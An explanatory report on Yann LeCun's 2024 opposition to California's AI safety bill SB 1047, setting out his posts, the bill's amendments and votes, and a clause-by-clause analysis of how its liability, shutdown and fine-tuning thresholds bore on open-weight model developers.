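# Yann LeCun's campaign against California's SB 1047 and for open-weight AI models

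## LeCun, open-weight models and the California bill

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist and a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. In 2024, while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. LeCun argued that the law should regulate how people use AI rather than the development of models. He also argued that the bill would stop companies from offering their models as free downloads, as Meta was doing. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

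Few other opponents of the bill had LeCun's standing in the field. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He had done postdoctoral research under Hinton and worked with Bengio at Bell Labs in the early 1990s, according to GeekWire. He is best known for his work on convolutional networks, an image-recognition design that banks came to use to read handwritten cheques. The Association for Computing Machinery, which gives the award, credited the three with sticking to deep learning when many of their peers doubted that it could work, according to Silicon Republic's *‘Nobel prize of computing’ reveals three winning fathers of AI revolution*. LeCun was by then a professor at New York University and Facebook's chief AI scientist, as ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019) noted.

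Of the three laureates, Hinton and Bengio endorsed SB 1047 from the day of its introduction and LeCun fought it, so citing a Turing Award cannot settle the argument. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded a start-up, AMI Labs, to build "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end. Judging by *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he is no more alarmed about AI than before.

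### What an open-weight release is

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. The weights store what the model has learned. The largest model Meta released in 2024, a version of Llama, had 405 billion weights, which take up roughly 800 gigabytes of disk space.

A company that has paid to train a model can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access. Most people use ChatGPT this way. Their text goes to the company's servers, where the model runs, and only the answer comes back. The company can watch for abuse, filter requests, close accounts, and fix the model or switch it off.

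The company can instead release the model as open-weight, posting the weights for anyone to download. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own or rented machines, and the developer cannot see what they ask it to do. The download does not include the filters that run on the company's servers. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and the weights retain that training, but anyone who has them can train the model further. This is called fine-tuning, and it changes the weights and can change the model's behaviour, including what it refuses.

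Fine-tuning also takes little data compared with the original training. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made a rough comparison in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), its analysis of the bill. Leaked specifications indicated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). OpenAI's own guidance was that its models begin to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, which makes the ratio 65 million to one. The committee warned that the leak might not be reliable, and a noticeable change in behaviour is much easier to produce than a new and dangerous skill. But the gap would still be large unless the leaked figure were wildly wrong.

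A developer also cannot take back an open-weight release. It can delete the file from its website, change the licence on later versions, or sue someone who breaks the licence, but none of this affects the copies already on other people's disks, which still work and can be copied again. If the developer finds a flaw, it can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. Much of the dispute over SB 1047 stems from this, because a law that holds developers responsible for their models after release is hardest on those who have given up control of them.

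Open weights also let researchers examine and alter a model directly, hospitals run it without sending patient records to an outside company, and start-ups build products on it without paying for the training. The committee saw a similar trade-off. Outside experts can inspect the workings of an open system, unlike those of a closed one, but bad actors can also alter it more easily.

LeCun and Meta usually call open-weight models "open source", and LeCun generally means open weights when he uses the term about SB 1047. This usage is loose. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. A developer can publish a model's weights while withholding the training code and revealing little about the data, and Llama's licence also restricted some uses. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source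 software, published a definition for AI in October 2024 that requires the code and detailed information about the training data as well as the weights. The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 had an easier test, that people could freely obtain, modify and redistribute the model. The final text has no such definition.

### The bill and its path

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill, formally named the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. As its sponsors, three advocacy groups officially backed the bill and lobbied for it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which works on catastrophic risks from AI; Encode Justice, a youth movement; and Economic Security California Action. Wiener wanted the few companies training the most powerful models to test them for safety before release, protect against theft and take other "basic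 precautions", as his office called them in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. Several of those companies had already voluntarily promised to do this. His office argued that, with Congress "paralyzed", California should make these precautions law.

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing to train, and to some large fine-tunes of them. The committee's analysis put the most advanced models of mid-2024 at about a tenth of that computing power, so the bill was aimed mainly at models that did not yet exist. The harms it covered were mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, from causes such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and other harms of comparable severity. The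 state's attorney general could sue developers who broke the rules. The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, but only if a later budget funded it.

FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a bill-tracking page, records these main steps:

| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | |
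| 2 April to 16 May | Three Senate committees approve it | 9–0, 11–0, 5–0 |
| 21 May | The Senate passes it | 32–1 |
| 5 June | Wiener amends it in the Assembly | |
| 18 June | The Assembly privacy committee approves it with amendments (in print 20 June) | 8–0 |
| 2 July | The Assembly judiciary committee approves it with amendments (in print 3 July) | 9–1 |
| 15 August | The Assembly appropriations committee approves it with amendments (in print 19 August) | 11–3 |
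| 22 August | The Assembly amends it again | |
| 28 August | The Assembly passes it | 48–16 |
| 29 August | The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it | |

The final record has the Assembly vote as 48–16 and the last Senate vote as 30–9, but some sources give other counts. Ghaffary (2024), writing on the evening of the Assembly vote, reported it as 41–9. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, gives the Senate vote as 29–9.

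Through the end of June, the bill received only one "no" in five recorded votes. Every later vote had some opposition, and the number of senators opposed rose from one in May to nine in August. The timing fits the loud public campaign that summer, but the votes alone cannot show who changed whose mind or how much influence LeCun had.

The bill was also changing. The June amendments made outside audits compulsory from 2028 and dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut down modified copies of their models outside their control. In August Wiener gave up a proposed state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and replaced a certification under penalty of perjury with an ordinary statement of compliance, as the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* show. He also replaced "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar legal standard of reasonable care. Calvin, writing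 for one of the sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, said the August changes came out of talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. Not all the changes favored industry, since they also brought the compulsory audits forward to 2026.

The changes to the bill matter when judging what people, including LeCun, said about it. In mid-July, Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that Daniel Jeffries, who ran an AI start-up, had complained that the threat of perjury had survived every round of changes. He was right at the time, but five weeks later the bill no longer contained that threat.

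Newsom objected in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how they were used. The legislature did not override the veto.

### Who was for it and who was against

Besides Hinton, Bengio and the three sponsors, the bill's supporters included Elon Musk, the Service Employees International Union in California, AI safety organisations such as Redwood Research, and more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies. LeCun's fellow opponents included Andrew Ng, a founder of the Google Brain research group, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor known for her work on computer vision. Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition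 of trade associations against it, and the official list of opponents in June included groups outside the AI industry, such as the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association. Some took positions in between. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thought in June that such regulation was premature, but concluded after the August amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, the main site from which people download open-weight models, told Goldman that he shared the aim of making developers more accountable but thought the bill was based on a misunderstanding of who trains models, since public bodies and groups of researchers do it too.

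### The claims in dispute

LeCun and his allies made four claims that evidence can test. The first was that the bill made developers liable for other people's misuse of their models. The California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly committee that developers would face penalties "for failing to foresee and block any harmful use" by others, and that liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm. Wiener replied in a public letter that July that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe followed a developer's failure to carry out its safety evaluation or take steps against catastrophic risk. This dispute is about what the bill means, so both readings can be checked against its text.

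The opponents also predicted that companies would stop releasing weights. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development", and LeCun made the same case in stronger terms. They reasoned that a company would not release a model it could not recall if it expected to be held liable for whatever a stranger did with it. The prediction holds only if their legal reading is right, the models that companies want to release are large enough for the law to cover, and the legal risk outweighs whatever the companies gain by giving models away.

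They also said that the bill would hurt start-ups and universities but not the largest firms. Few small companies or academic laboratories could spend $100 million on training a model, so the bill would seldom have applied to them directly, and Wiener's office said from the start that it created no new obligations for start-ups. Any harm would have had to come indirectly, through the loss of free models to build on. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, instead expected the rules to discourage new developers of large models and so entrench the existing ones.

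Finally, LeCun held that the danger did not justify the burden of the bill. Hinton and Bengio disagreed, and no amendment could have settled the matter. If the liability claim is wrong, much of the prediction about open weights and much of the worry about start-ups are wrong too. The argument about danger, however, does not depend on how the bill was drafted. Someone who thinks a catastrophe from these models is close to impossible has no reason to accept even a light, carefully written law to prevent it, while someone who thinks it likely would accept a clumsy one.

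## What LeCun said about SB 1047 in 2024

LeCun argued against SB 1047 mostly in short posts on X (formerly Twitter), but the principle behind them was older than the bill. In 2021, soon after the European Union proposed its AI rules, he told AFP, "I am generally in favour of regulating a particular application rather than a ..." (*Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech*, The Star). He was sceptical of the EU rules, though milder than Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who called them a disaster. LeCun already worked for Meta, but the company did not release its first Llama model until 2023, so he cannot have adopted the principle to protect Llama.

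His tone in 2024 was much harsher. These were his main statements on the bill:

| Date in 2024 | What LeCun wrote | What he was responding to | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Asked whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry" | The bill, then before the Assembly | Prediction, put as a question |
| Probably by 1 July | "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die" | Unclear | Prediction |
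| About 1 July | Reportedly called a backer of the bill a "doomsday cult master" | Unclear | Attack on a person |
| 12 July | The bill would "essentially kill open source AI" | An argument by Andrew Ng | Prediction that depends on a reading of the bill |
| August | Endorsed an article against the bill | Fei-Fei Li's article in Fortune | Endorsement of someone else's reading |
| 11 September | Many supporters had a "distorted view" of AI | A letter from AI company employees, which Hinton had endorsed | Judgement about AI's capabilities, and attack on people |

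LeCun never cited a clause of the bill in the passages that reporters quoted. He predicted the bill's effects and left the legal argument to people like Ng.

### The warnings about start-ups

LeCun asked his question about the Californian technology industry just after the Senate passed the bill. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) quoted it together with his warning about start-ups, which has no exact date. In the warning, he wrote that without open-source AI there would be no AI start-up ecosystem and no academic research on large models. Meta would be fine, he wrote, but the start-ups would die. He said this seemed "pretty apocalyptic" to him, which was probably a dig at people who fear an apocalypse from AI itself.

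LeCun assumed in this warning that the bill would remove open models. He gave no reason for thinking so, and his opponents disputed it. His view that open models are valuable did have support outside Meta. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, told a Y Combinator event in July that with open-weight models "more small players can bring their ideas to market", according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. But Khan was describing a benefit to small companies, and LeCun's claim that start-ups "will just die" went much further. Many start-ups build on paid access to closed models and could have continued to do so.

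The question about California looks even weaker. The bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it had its offices, so a company could not have escaped it by moving to Texas unless it also gave up its Californian customers. If the bill had damaged the industry, much of the damage would have reached companies elsewhere too, and it is hard to see why California's industry in particular would have ended.

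Wiener told Lovely that the bill would do none of the "apocalyptic" things its critics warned of. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who supported the bill, predicted that the "stifling of AI progress that critics doomsay about will fail to materialize". Like the critics' warnings, these were predictions by people who had taken a side. Lovely also asked why a company rich enough to train a record-breaking model could not afford basic safety practices. The question is a fair reply to Andreessen Horowitz's complaint about burdens on start-ups "just getting off the ground", but it doesn't address LeCun's concern about start-ups that download Meta's models and train no large models of their own.

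### "Essentially kill open source AI"

On 12 July LeCun shared what he called an "excellent argument" by Ng against the "ignominious" bill. LeCun wrote in the post that the bill "would essentially kill open source AI and significantly slow down or stop AI innovation" (reproduced in Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*).

The argument he shared was probably *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, a letter in which Ng called the bill an attack on open source and complained that its requirements were unclear. In an earlier letter, *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng had objected that the builder of a large model might be liable if somebody else used it to cause, for example, $500 million of damage. Ng wrote that no builder could ensure this would never happen, so the bill would stifle developers, especially open-source ones.

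Ng's two letters come closest to providing a legal argument for LeCun's July post, though Ng's reading of the bill has to be checked against its text. LeCun did not write the letters and approved of them in only one sentence, so he may not have agreed with every detail. His post shows that he opposed the bill and that open-source AI was his main reason. It doesn't show which duty he thought Meta would be unable to meet, or whether he was concerned about liability for the original developer or for people who modify a model.

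LeCun's prediction is also vague about the size of the effect. Almost any safety rule slows something down, so "slow down or stop" could mean anything from a minor nuisance to the end of the field. "Kill open source AI" is clearer but harder to defend. Later that month Meta released its largest Llama model yet, and Understanding AI pointed out that SB 1047 would not apply to it. Start-ups and laboratories could have kept using the open models they already had. LeCun's claim makes sense only as a forecast about later, larger models and how much the rest of the open-source world depends on getting them. He may well have meant this, though he didn't say so in the post.

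In August he endorsed Li's article in Fortune. Li, whose start-up was backed by Andreessen Horowitz, wrote of the shutdown requirement that "this kill switch will devastate the open-source community". Her complaint was out of date, because the June amendments had narrowed that requirement. But the amendments did not settle the separate question of liability, so supporters who treated them as a full answer to the open-source objection were overstating their case.

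Wiener tried to reassure the bill's open-source critics. "I'm a strong supporter of open source," he said in a remark that GZERO Media quoted in June. But a well-meant law can still deter companies from releasing their models. Bengio (2024) addressed the disagreement more directly in Fortune on 15 August. He also called himself a lifelong supporter of open source, but did not think it "always good no matter the circumstances". He compared the bill to the safety rules for cars, electrical appliances and buildings, and hoped that further amendments would address some of the industry's main concerns. Bengio thus accepted that safety might sometimes justify limits on open releases, while LeCun, in his posts, treated the loss of open releases as reason enough to reject the bill.

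### The "doomsday cult" post

LeCun also attacked the people behind the bill, but his harshest attack is poorly documented. *Yann LeCun Labels California SB1047 Author as "Doomsday Cult Master"* (2024), a machine-written item on the website Creati.ai dated 1 July, identifies his target as Nirit Weiss-Blatt and wrongly calls her the bill's author. Wiener wrote the bill. Weiss-Blatt writes about technology and the media and has criticised AI doomsday campaigns. Most likely, LeCun shared or quoted something she wrote about one of the bill's backers, and the software confused her with her subject.

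The same item describes the target as the director of an academic think tank. That would fit Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm was one of the bill's three sponsors. But the item is too muddled to prove that LeCun meant Hendrycks, or even that "doomsday cult master" was his exact phrase. It also contains a loose paraphrase of LeCun's warning about start-ups, in which Meta copes by giving up open models while many start-ups go bankrupt, so he had probably made that argument by 1 July.

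Other opponents were making the same kind of attack. Many pointed to effective altruism, a movement strongly focused on the danger of AI wiping out humanity. Goldman reported that Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, responded "EA just doing EA things" to a list of supporting organisations with ties to the movement, some of them funded by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It was fair to ask who was paying for the campaign for the bill and what they believed, but the answer could not show that the bill was bad. Someone who thought the idea of AI causing extinction was absurd could still want developers to guard against a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage.

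The backers' main reply was that they were not campaigning about extinction. The bill's author, Wiener, told Lovely that he was far more focused on catastrophes well short of it, as did Teri Olle of Economic Security California and Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice. Olle's and Revanur's groups were two of the bill's three sponsors. The reply was only partial, because it did not cover the third sponsor, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, which the "doomsday" label fitted best.

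The bill's supporters also questioned its opponents' motives. Olle called the industry "allergic to regulation because they've never been meaningfully regulated". Lovely accused Andreessen Horowitz's partners of lying about the bill and concluded that "AI's capitalists" were defending their perceived material interests.

### The September exchange with Hinton

By September the bill was awaiting Newsom's decision. On the 9th, more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies, including Meta, urged him in a letter to sign it. They warned that powerful models could soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Hinton endorsed the letter the next day, and LeCun replied on the 11th, according to VentureBeat.

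Hinton had already backed the bill on 7 August, when he signed the *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) with Bengio, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The four called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They noted that it created no licensing regime, and thought serious risks could emerge within years rather than decades.

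LeCun answered that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He blamed inexperience and "naïveté on how difficult the next steps in AI will be". He also thought they wildly overestimated their employer's lead and their own ability to make fast progress.

LeCun's charge doesn't fit Hinton, who had worked on neural networks for decades and had supervised LeCun's postdoctoral research. Hinton had also left Google the year before, so he had no employer whose lead he could overestimate. The charge fits the employees better. People who work long hours on a product may well overrate it, and LeCun had seen many waves of enthusiasm in AI that younger researchers had not. But the employees could also see work inside their companies that outsiders could not, which is a reason to take them more seriously. Several of their employers opposed the bill, so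 the signatories weren't simply repeating a company line. And even if LeCun correctly explained why they held their view, that wouldn't show the view was false.

LeCun's insult contains the factual claim that the next steps in AI would be hard and would take longer than the bill's supporters expected. This claim is easier to test against later events than anything else he said about the bill in 2024. It would also have counted against the bill no matter how carefully Wiener drafted it.

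It doesn't fit well with his July prediction. If models were nowhere near able to help cause mass casualties, their developers had little to fear from a law about mass casualties. Meta could have tested its next Llama, found nothing alarming and released it. The two views are consistent only if the cost of compliance, or the fear of an unpredictable court, would stop companies from releasing even harmless models. A company's lawyers might well reason that way, but LeCun did not make that argument in either post.

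### Whether the amendments changed his message

LeCun did not soften his wording as the bill was weakened. In July, after Wiener had already narrowed the shutdown requirement, he wrote that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI." His next recorded statement came in September, after the larger changes in August, and was about the supporters' view of AI rather than open source. He was answering the employees' letter, which discussed dangerous capabilities, and that is enough to explain the change of subject.

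Anthropic, by contrast, asked for specific changes, got many of them and cautiously came round to the bill, though it remained wary of overly broad enforcement and expansive reporting requirements, as Fortune (2024) reported. LeCun objected to regulating the development of models at all, and the amended bill still did that. His continued opposition was therefore consistent with the position he had held since 2021 and does not suggest that he missed the amendments. But by the end of August some of the complaints he had endorsed no longer described the bill, and there is no sign that he told his followers so.

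### How much his posts mattered

After the veto, Ng wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that LeCun was among many people who had been "instrumental in defeating the bill". He also named Martin Casado, an Andreessen Horowitz partner who had organised opposition, and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. Ng was thanking his allies, and he gave no evidence that any one of them had changed Newsom's mind.

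Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story*, an account by the bill's supporters, gives some reason to doubt that posts on X decided the outcome. It reports that Andreessen Horowitz's campaign got most of the attention there, but that the firm was only one of several major opponents and perhaps not the most politically influential. It also prominently features Nancy Pelosi, who could reach the governor without social media.

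Newsom's reasons resemble LeCun's, but he could also have taken them from Ng, or from the trade groups and members of Congress who had been lobbying against the bill for months. He objected that the bill focused on models' size and cost instead of their use, which Ng had been arguing in his letters and in TIME magazine. He also complained that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", a point LeCun had made less politely on 11 September.

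## What the bill's text said about liability for open weights

LeCun's July prediction relied on a claim he left Andrew Ng to make, that SB 1047 would make the developer of an open model liable when someone else used it to do harm. Wiener rewrote nearly every relevant definition between May and August 2024, so the details depend on the version. No version made a developer liable simply because someone else misused its model. The attorney general always had to show that the developer had broken one of its own duties. But some of those duties concerned what other people might do with the model after release, and several of the best-known rebuttals to the claim don't mention them.

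The text of 5 June still shows, struck out, the wording that the Senate had passed two weeks earlier. The text of 3 July stayed in print until mid-August, and the enrolled text is the one Newsom vetoed. They differ most on these points:

| | Passed by the Senate in May | In print from 3 July | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or comparable performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Unchanged |
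| When a fine-tune became someone else's responsibility | Never | At 3×10^25 operations | At 3×10^25 operations and over $10 million |
| Standard of safety | Tests had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a dangerous capability | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| What the developer had to be able to shut down | Copies on all computers held by "a person" | "A covered model", and derivatives the developer controlled | Only what the developer controlled |
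| Fines where no harm or threat had arisen | Yes, from 2026 | Yes, from 2026 | No |

### Which developers the bill covered

In May the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or likely to perform as well as a model trained with that much computing in 2024. Researchers keep getting more out of the same computing power, so the performance test would have covered smaller and cheaper models every year. Wiener dropped it on 5 June and added the $100 million minimum training cost. Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who writes Understanding AI, thought this concession might eventually make the bill ineffective, because computing gets cheaper and companies might never need to spend $100 million on a model. From 2027 a state body could have changed the operations threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million minimum.

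Wiener also narrowed the meaning of "developer". In the spring the term covered anyone who creates, owns or "otherwise has responsibility for" a model, except end users and people building applications on somebody else's model. From 20 June it covered only those who originally trained a covered model or fine-tuned one on a very large scale. Under this definition, a university laboratory that downloaded a covered model and adapted it on a normal research budget had none of a developer's duties.

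Andreessen Horowitz nevertheless claimed in July that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists this among the opponents' false claims, which is a little unfair, because the fine-tuning clause had no minimum in dollars until Wiener added one of $10 million in August. In the July text, a fine-tuned model became a new covered model once the fine-tuning took 3×10^25 operations. After 2027 the proposed Frontier Model Division could have lowered that threshold, although it would have had to base the change on the scientific literature and recognised standards. The firm had found a real gap, but it described the gap as if it were the main effect of the bill. At 2024 prices no start-up would have crossed the threshold by accident, since Lee put the cost of 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million, which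 makes the cost of 3×10^25 about $30 million.

### Llama 3.1 against the thresholds

The largest Llama model of 2024 shows how far these lines were from ordinary use. A common estimate of training compute multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens and then by six. For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to produce the model's output and about four more to work out how to correct the weights. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

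6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8×10^25 operations

This is 38% of the threshold, so SB 1047 did not cover the model. Now suppose a hospital fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of medical text:

6 × 405 billion × 1 billion ≈ 2.4×10^21 operations

That is about one twelve-thousandth of the fine-tuning threshold and costs about $2,400 at Lee's price. To reach the threshold, the hospital would need about 12 trillion tokens, nearly four-fifths of the amount Meta used to train the model. Even then, the fine-tuning clause would not apply, because it concerned only fine-tunes of covered models, and Llama 3.1 was not one.

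So the hospital had nothing to fear, and neither did anyone else building on the open models of 2024. The developer of a larger successor had more reason to worry. If someone else became responsible for a modified model only after spending tens of millions of dollars on it, the original developer remained responsible for every cheaper modification, which in practice means nearly all of them.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which wrote the threshold into the bill in June, acknowledged the problem in its analysis. The original developer would have to guarantee a model's safety through fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the original compute, and the committee wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible." The committee's own example of fine-tuning that changes a model's behaviour used 200,000 tokens, which on a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take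 about a sixty-millionth of the threshold compute. The committee deferred the problem by letting the state adjust the thresholds from 2027, once people knew more about how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe.

Earlier drafts were worse for open-weight developers, though. Brookings points out that under the May text, the original developer would remain liable even if other people altered the model indefinitely. The 5 June text moved responsibility away from the original developer once fine-tuning exceeded 25% of the original compute. A fixed threshold of 3×10^25 operations was better for the makers of very large models. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the 25% rule would have required 2.5×10^26 operations of fine-tuning, while the fixed threshold was only 3% of the original compute.

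### What a developer had to do

The spring drafts included a "limited duty exemption", which exempted developers from most of the bill if they could show that a model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Developers could claim the exemption before training began. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that this was a catch-22, since developers can only find out what a model can do by training and testing it. The privacy committee agreed that the exemption was confusing and removed it in June. After that, every developer of a covered model had to do the full set of safety work, even if the model was harmless.

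The final text required the developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. This plan had to set out how the developer would test the model, how the tests dealt with later modifications by other people, and what would make the developer shut the model down. The developer then had to publish the plan, leaving out trade secrets and anything dangerous to reveal, and put senior staff in charge of carrying it out.

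Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It also had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable such a harm.

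The bill required the developer, after release, to carry out yearly reviews, undergo yearly outside audits from 2026, send the attorney general a yearly statement of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Wiener repeatedly pointed out that developers did not need a licence or anyone's permission to release a model. A company could publish its weights once it judged them safe enough, though it might have to defend that judgement later.

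### Copies outside the developer's control

The bill's term for other people's copies was "covered model derivative". It included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and fine-tuned copies below the threshold (with a complication that comes up later). Some of the developer's duties applied only to derivatives "controlled by the developer", while others applied to derivatives in general:

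| Duty in the final text | Did it extend to derivatives in strangers' hands? |
|---|---|
| Protect against theft and misuse | No |
| Be able to shut the model down | No |
| Report safety incidents | No |
| Test for the risks of derivatives | Yes |
| Take reasonable care over safeguards before release | Yes |
| Take reasonable care that people can trace harm to the model | Yes, as far as reasonably possible |
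| Not release if the risk is unreasonable | Yes |

The drafters repeatedly limited duties to copies under the developer's control, so the omission of that limit elsewhere looks deliberate. Courts generally assume that when a legislature uses a phrase in one clause and leaves it out of the next, it meant to. A judge would very probably have concluded that a developer had to consider how strangers might fine-tune a model before releasing it.

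The safeguards duty is the best textual support for LeCun and Ng's argument. The bill's text imposed the same duty on developers of open and closed models, but open-weight developers had far fewer ways to meet it because they could not filter requests or close accounts.

All four duties that extended to other people's copies, though, concerned what the developer did before or at release. No developer had to monitor downloaders or track down rogue copies. The spring wording was stricter. It called for reasonable safeguards to "prevent an individual from being able to use" the model to create a derivative that is then used to cause critical harm, and it made the original developer set requirements for people who built derivatives. Ng's complaint that no builder could ensure its model would never do harm fits the spring wording better than the final one, although even the spring wording required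 only reasonable safeguards.

### The shutdown clause

The privacy committee described the full shutdown requirement as a source of "constant consternation" among open-source developers, and its history is less clear than either side suggested. In his public letter of 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), the senator wrote that he believed the bill had never required developers to be able to shut down derivatives they no longer controlled. By contrast, Brookings holds that the earlier versions "unambiguously" required developer control.

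The text that the Senate passed does not support this. It defined a full shutdown as stopping a model, including all copies and derivatives, on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person". Elsewhere the bill defined a person as any individual, company or other private organisation. An open-source programmer who read the clause in May and concluded that it covered the copy on her own laptop was therefore reading it as written, though a sensible court might well have decided that "a person" meant the developer, because the alternative was absurd.

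On 5 June Wiener replaced "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. He also exempted models that people had obtained under a standard licence without individual negotiation, which is how most open models circulate. The Chamber of Commerce found this exemption hard to interpret. The privacy committee then rewrote the whole definition, which from 20 June listed the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer".

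The June wording was ambiguous, although Wiener's letter called it "crystal clear". The committee had plainly meant to exempt open models, and an unmodified copy on someone else's computer seemed to be exempt because it counted as a derivative. But the text referred to "a covered model" without mentioning control, and a model does not obviously stop being covered when someone downloads it. Brookings, though impatient with the bill's opponents, accepts that this tension could have caused real confusion. Fei-Fei Li's complaint about the kill switch, which LeCun endorsed in August, was therefore less outdated than the June amendment makes it look.

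The 22 August text limited the shutdown requirement to covered models and derivatives that the developer controlled, so the kill-switch objection no longer applied to downloaded copies. The bill still required anyone operating a large computing cluster to be able to cut off a customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model, whether the customer was training models or running them. This rule would not have affected a start-up with a rack of its own servers.

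### From "reasonable assurance" to reasonable care

Much of the anger at the bill was about how sure a developer had to be that a model was safe. Brookings quotes researchers at Caltech who objected that showing a model to be safe in every possible use was "virtually impossible". They were right, but the bill at that point required only "reasonable assurance", and its text stated that this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". The spring wording, which was removed by 5 June, came closer to what the researchers feared. It required tests to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability.

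The meaning of "reasonable assurance" was still unclear to lawyers, because courts had seldom had to apply it to anything like an AI model. In August Wiener replaced it with reasonable care, the ordinary test of negligence, which is based on what a sensible person would have done in the same position. Brookings thinks the change probably made the bill less rigorous about safety but more legally certain, which seems fair. The final text also listed four factors for courts to consider, none of them conclusive: how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

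A textbook formula gives an idea of how negligence works. The American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that a person is careless if they skip a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

A developer can take reasonable care without preventing every harm. Suppose extra testing costs $2 million and would lower the chance of a $600 million attack by one percentage point. The expected saving is $6 million, so skipping the tests is careless. If testing would lower the chance by only a tenth of a point, the expected saving is $600,000, and a reasonable developer could skip it. Courts use this comparison as a guide rather than calculating it, and nobody knows the real probabilities for AI models.

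For an open-weight developer, the most effective precaution is not to release the model, but then the public loses everything it would have done with it. Lee asked in July whether the bill allowed a developer to count such benefits. If a future Llama helped one group of criminals attack a power company and helped a thousand power companies find their own weaknesses, could Meta argue that the release was worth the risk? He thought the answer was hard to predict. Negligence law usually weighs an activity's usefulness against its dangers, so Meta's argument became stronger a few weeks later, when the bill's standard changed to reasonable care. The bill never explicitly settled the question, and a sentence doing so would have met the open-source objection better than most of Wiener's amendments.

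The August amendments also eased the ban on release, though this change drew less notice. The July text barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can cause or enable" a critical harm. The final text changed this to an unreasonable risk that it "will cause or materially enable" one. Almost any capable model can contribute something to a disaster, so the July wording might have barred the release of many of them.

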